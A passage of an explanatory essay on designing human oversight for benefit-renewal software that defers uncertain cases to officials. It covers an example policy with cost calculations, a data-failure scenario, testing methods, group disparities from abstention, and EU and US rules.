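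Finally, the policy should name who can overrule the system and who can switch it off. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban define oversight as actual power to intervene, which includes modifying, suspending or ending the system's use. Australia's DEWR had that power but took almost ten months to use it. A policy can make intervening easier by giving the power to more than one person and specifying in advance what happens to payments when the software is off.

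### A complete example

Suppose an invented rent benefit comes up for renewal for 10,000 people a month, or about 500 each working day. Officials can review 600 cases a month, or 30 a day. The costs are those of the housing benefit example. Renewing an ineligible person for a year costs 300, or about 6 a week. A wrong refusal costs 1,200, an official's time costs 40 per case, and each week without money does 15 of harm to an eligible person. The policy might read:

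1. The software may renew an award. Only an official may reduce, suspend or end one.
2. Payment continues while a renewal is undecided.
3. The software renews for 12 months if the chance that the person is eligible is at least 87 per cent. It sends other cases to an official.
4. If more than 150 cases are waiting, the software sends officials only those below 75 per cent. If more than 300 are waiting, it sends only those below 50 per cent. It gives the rest a short renewal of two to four months, chosen at random.
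5. Officials receive at most 135 new cases a week. If there are more, the people most likely to be eligible get short renewals.
6. Officials first take cases in which someone has lost payment, then the oldest.
7. An official who needs evidence writes and telephones, and allows 30 days. If there is no reply, the official may suspend payment. Once the person replies, the agency restores payment within two working days, with arrears, while it decides.
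8. If the agency has not decided within 30 working days, excluding time spent waiting for the person's evidence, it renews the award for six months. It can't reclaim that money unless the person gave false information.
9. If more than 45 cases in a day are uncertain, the software alerts the duty manager. If a data source has failed, everyone whose only problem is that source gets a short renewal. Officials telephone ten of these people a day, chosen at random.
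10. Officials may overrule the software and see all the records it used. They must give specific reasons for a refusal, but need no special justification for disagreeing with the software.
11. The duty manager and the head of appeals may each suspend the software. Awards due to expire are then extended a month at a time.

The 87 per cent comes from Chow's rule, because a review costing 40 is worthwhile only if the chance of wasting 300 is above about 13 per cent. Payment continues during the wait, so waiting does little harm and would barely change the threshold by itself. The lower steps reflect the shortage of review places. At 75 per cent, a review has to prevent an expected loss of at least 75 to justify using a place. The weekly limit of 135 is 90 per cent of capacity, which leaves officials some slack.

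The last clause matters because officials couldn't take on 500 cases a day. On the figures below, extending all 10,000 awards for a month would waste just under 10,000 on ineligible people, while letting them lapse for a month would cause eligible people more than 600,000 in harm.

### An ordinary day and a data failure

On an ordinary day the records indicate that 475 of the 500 people are eligible, and 98 per cent of those 475 are. Of the other 25, twelve have no record and an 80 per cent chance of being eligible, eight have conflicting records and a 60 per cent chance, and five have records that suggest they are ineligible and a 20 per cent chance. All 25 uncertain cases go to officials, who are busy 83 per cent of the time and take about a fifth of a day per case on average, excluding time spent waiting for evidence.

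Then the supply of employers' wage records fails for ten working days, and uncertain cases triple to 75 a day.

| What the software finds | Ordinary day | Action | During the failure | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records confirm eligibility | 475 | Renew for 12 months | 425 | Renew for 12 months |
| A record is missing | 12 | Send to an official | 62 | Short renewal |
| Records conflict | 8 | Send to an official | 8 | Send to an official |
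| Records suggest ineligibility | 5 | Send to an official | 5 | Send to an official |
| **Sent to officials** | **25** | | **13** | |

If the failure struck at random, about 95 per cent of the 62 people with a missing record are eligible, because 50 of them would normally have been confirmed and 98 per cent of those are eligible. Software trained on ordinary days would give each of the 62 only an 80 per cent chance of being eligible. A short renewal lasts three months on average, so it costs 75 if the person is ineligible. The expected cost is therefore about 4 per person in this group, and it would be only 15 even if the 80 per cent were right.

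Without clauses 4, 5 and 9, the software would send officials 75 cases a day when they can handle 30. The backlog would reach 450 cases after ten days. Once the records returned, officials would have room for only five extra cases a day, so clearing the backlog would take another 90 working days.

| Response to the failure | Largest backlog | Working days to clear it | Loss from waiting and wrong payments |
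|---|---|---|---|
| Defer everyone and stop payment | 450 | 90 | About 46,000 |
| Defer everyone and keep paying | 450 | 90 | About 9,000 |
| Follow the policy | None | None | About 2,600 |

The final figure assumes that the manager acts on the alert at once and applies the surge rule to cases already sent to officials that morning. It would rise to about 5,600 if only 90 per cent of the extra 50 people were eligible, for example because the failure mainly affected people with irregular wages. The ten daily telephone calls are meant to detect this.

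Short renewals also postpone work. About 120 of the 620 people would probably still lack a record when their cases came back. If they all returned in the same fortnight, officials would have 37 cases a day. Because the policy varies the length of the renewals, only about three return each day, which brings the daily total to 28, and officials can just manage that. On an ordinary day the postponement isn't worth it, since the agency would pay for the extra months and usually still have to do the review.

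### Testing the policy

An agency can first run last year's cases through the new rules. It should keep the original dates and the officials' actual working hours, because shuffling the cases would hide the weeks when officials had more than they could review. Past outcomes also aren't always correct. A Medicaid agency's files would show that someone who never returned a form lost coverage, but she may still have been eligible. If the replay treated her as ineligible, it would count software as accurate for cutting off people like her. The agency should leave such cases out of the accuracy figures, or investigate a sample of them.

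A replay can't show how staff will behave, so the agency also needs surge drills. Software companies often switch off parts of their own systems on purpose, a practice Netflix popularized in the early 2010s with a program that shut down its servers at random. A benefits agency could disconnect the wage records from a copy of its system one morning. In the example, the alert should go out early that afternoon. The agency would learn whether the duty manager received it, knew what to do and could send the right letters. It should hold at least one drill when experienced staff are away.

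Such systems are usually judged on accuracy, but an accurate system can still leave people unpaid for months. The agency should also measure the time from a wrongly stopped payment to its reinstatement, which HMRC could not report. Suppose 100 people lose payments by mistake, 90 get them back after five days, and ten are still waiting after 60. The average wait is five days for those reinstated, but already 10.5 days and rising for all 100. The agency should therefore include unfinished cases in the average and publish the longest waits.

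It must also check some of the software's own renewals. Forty random checks a month, done in quiet hours, would give 480 a year. If ten of those renewals were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 1 and 4 per cent. That estimate is accurate enough to tell whether the assumed 2 per cent is reasonable, but the checks would be too slow to catch a sudden fault.

Governments often start with small trials (OECD, 2025), but HMRC's experience shows that a trial is a poor guide if the agency then changes the checks. In the OECD's survey of 27 countries, only 40 per cent of people thought that governments using AI to help process and approve applications was good for users. Publishing waiting times would at least let people judge the effect on users.

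### When abstaining widens gaps between groups

A single threshold applied to everyone can affect groups differently. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models on five image and text datasets in which a misleading shortcut usually gives the right answer. In one, the model had to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

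The researchers raised the confidence threshold and measured accuracy on the cases the models still answered. Average accuracy rose in all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-performing group improved less or fell. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, when the model answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst group and from 77 to 95 per cent for the next-worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. In a test of recognising hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell because the model was wrong more often on that group when it was more confident.

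An invented example shows how this happens:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Correct if the software decides every case | 900 (90%) | 140 (70%) | 1,040 (87%) |
| Deferred | 200 (20%) | 60 (30%) | 260 (22%) |
| Correct among the rest | 780 of 800 (98%) | 100 of 140 (71%) | 880 of 940 (94%) |

The software defers 80 of the 100 cases it would get wrong in the larger group, but only 20 of the 60 in the smaller group, because it is confident in its wrong answers to the other 40. The overall figure improves by seven points, but the smaller group gains almost nothing and waits more often.

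Under approve-only automation, the software can't turn those confident errors into refusals. The remaining difference between groups is how often they have to wait, so the agency should measure what share of eligible people in each group it defers, and do so again each time the threshold moves. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that a system abstains equally often for all groups at every threshold only if its confidence score is statistically independent of group. A system can therefore defer all groups equally often at a threshold of 87 per cent but not at 75 per cent.

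Unequal deferral isn't always unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined software that predicts students' answers and abstains on about a fifth of them. The abstention rate was 19 to 22 per cent for every gender category, but 15 to 18 per cent for younger year groups and 22 to 29 per cent for older ones. The paper attributes the difference between year groups to harder cases among older students, and notes that equal rates would require a separate threshold for each group. Broad categories can also hide problems in smaller subgroups, which researchers usually leave unchecked, according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026).

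In Britain, setting a separate threshold for an ethnic group could be unlawful discrimination, but *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) argues that using the same threshold for everyone also carries legal risk. If a lender withholds uncertain predictions from its loan officers, applicants from groups with little credit history get slower, less consistent decisions than similar applicants from other groups. The paper argues that this can count as a disadvantage under the Equality Act 2010.

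Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the officer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, although they acknowledge that this may not improve decisions. It also wouldn't shorten the queue, because an officer still has to decide every case. Jones and colleagues had more success by training models to be about equally accurate for each group before any abstention. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy for every group. Their method requires knowing people's groups during training, and an agency may not know them. For benefits, getting better records for the people the software keeps deferring may help more than any adjustment to the threshold.

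### What official rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for over-reliance on their output, and override them. Overseers must also be able to interrupt a system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state".

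Article 14 doesn't define a safe state. The meaning is fairly clear for a factory robot, but a provider of benefits software could claim to comply if the program stops cleanly, even if 10,000 awards then expire. The article also doesn't cover how many cases the overseers can handle or what happens to people while they wait. Technical standards could fill some of these gaps, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

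There is still time to write them. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, apply from 2 December 2027. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them from 2 August 2026, as National Law Review explains. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028.

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. AI used to decide whether people remain eligible for benefits is presumed to qualify. Agencies must test such systems, assess the effects of both using and not using AI, and monitor the results. Where practicable, they must include a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.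 People affected must have access to timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.

The memorandum comes closer than Article 14 to covering harm from abstention, because its list of risks includes cases in which software silently declines to act. But it sets no number of days for "timely" review and doesn't require agencies to have enough reviewers. An agency must safely stop using a system that breaks the rules, but the memorandum doesn't specify what should happen to the people whose cases the system was handling. The memorandum also doesn't bind the state offices that run Medicaid.

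Agencies can also decide that a system isn't high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August the government's personnel office told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the evidence. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that such a tool can still strongly influence who gets hired. A benefits agency could similarly argue that software that only chooses whose file goes to an official doesn't decide anything. It would then have no duty under the memorandum to test how that choice affects the queue. FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the April 2026 deadline for these safeguards. Some had complied, others had reclassified systems or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

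### Can harms be priced?

Any threshold for sending cases to officials implies a judgment about how much worse one outcome is than another. If an agency sends people to officials only when their chance of being eligible is below 87 per cent, it is treating a wrong renewal as about 7.5 times as bad as a review, even if nobody has written that down. Critics of a policy like the one above may object that nobody can put a number on an eviction, and that trying to do so disguises a political choice as arithmetic. They are right that the choice is political, but an agency that refuses to state the numbers still makes it.

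The harm estimates often need to be only roughly right. In the example, decisions on an ordinary day stay the same whether the harm of a wrong renewal is set at 200 or 2,000. If the agency deferred everyone during the data failure, stopping payments would do less harm than continuing them only if a week without money were less than a fifth as harmful as assumed.

The choice to keep paying the five people a day whose records suggest they are ineligible is more sensitive. Continuing payment causes harm of 4.8 a week on average and stopping it causes 3, so stopping would be better by this calculation. The policy continues payment because officials usually reach these people within a day, and because the records may be misleading, as HMRC's were in Northern Ireland. Continuing payment would be hard to defend if people waited months for officials to reach them. An agency can also exempt some harms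 from the calculation, for instance by forbidding officials to suspend payment to anyone with an eviction date.

### Does a moving threshold treat like cases differently?

Clause 4, like the rule of Saketos and colleagues, can treat people with identical records differently depending on how busy the officials are.

A fixed threshold doesn't solve the problem, because those people would then wait for different lengths of time. In the example, someone deferred at the end of the data failure would wait three weeks for an official, compared with a few hours on an ordinary day. Unless the agency pays for enough officials to cover its worst week, it has to choose which kind of inequality to accept.

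The agency can make that inequality easier to justify by moving the threshold only in the person's favour. Nobody in the example loses money because the office is busy, and the agency keeps paying people while they answer an official's questions. Software that refused more people when the queue was long would be much harder to defend, even if it minimised the total cost. The agency can also change the threshold once a week instead of after every case, so that people whose awards expire in the same week face the same rule. If it records the threshold in each decision letter, someone who appeals can check whether the agency applied it correctly.
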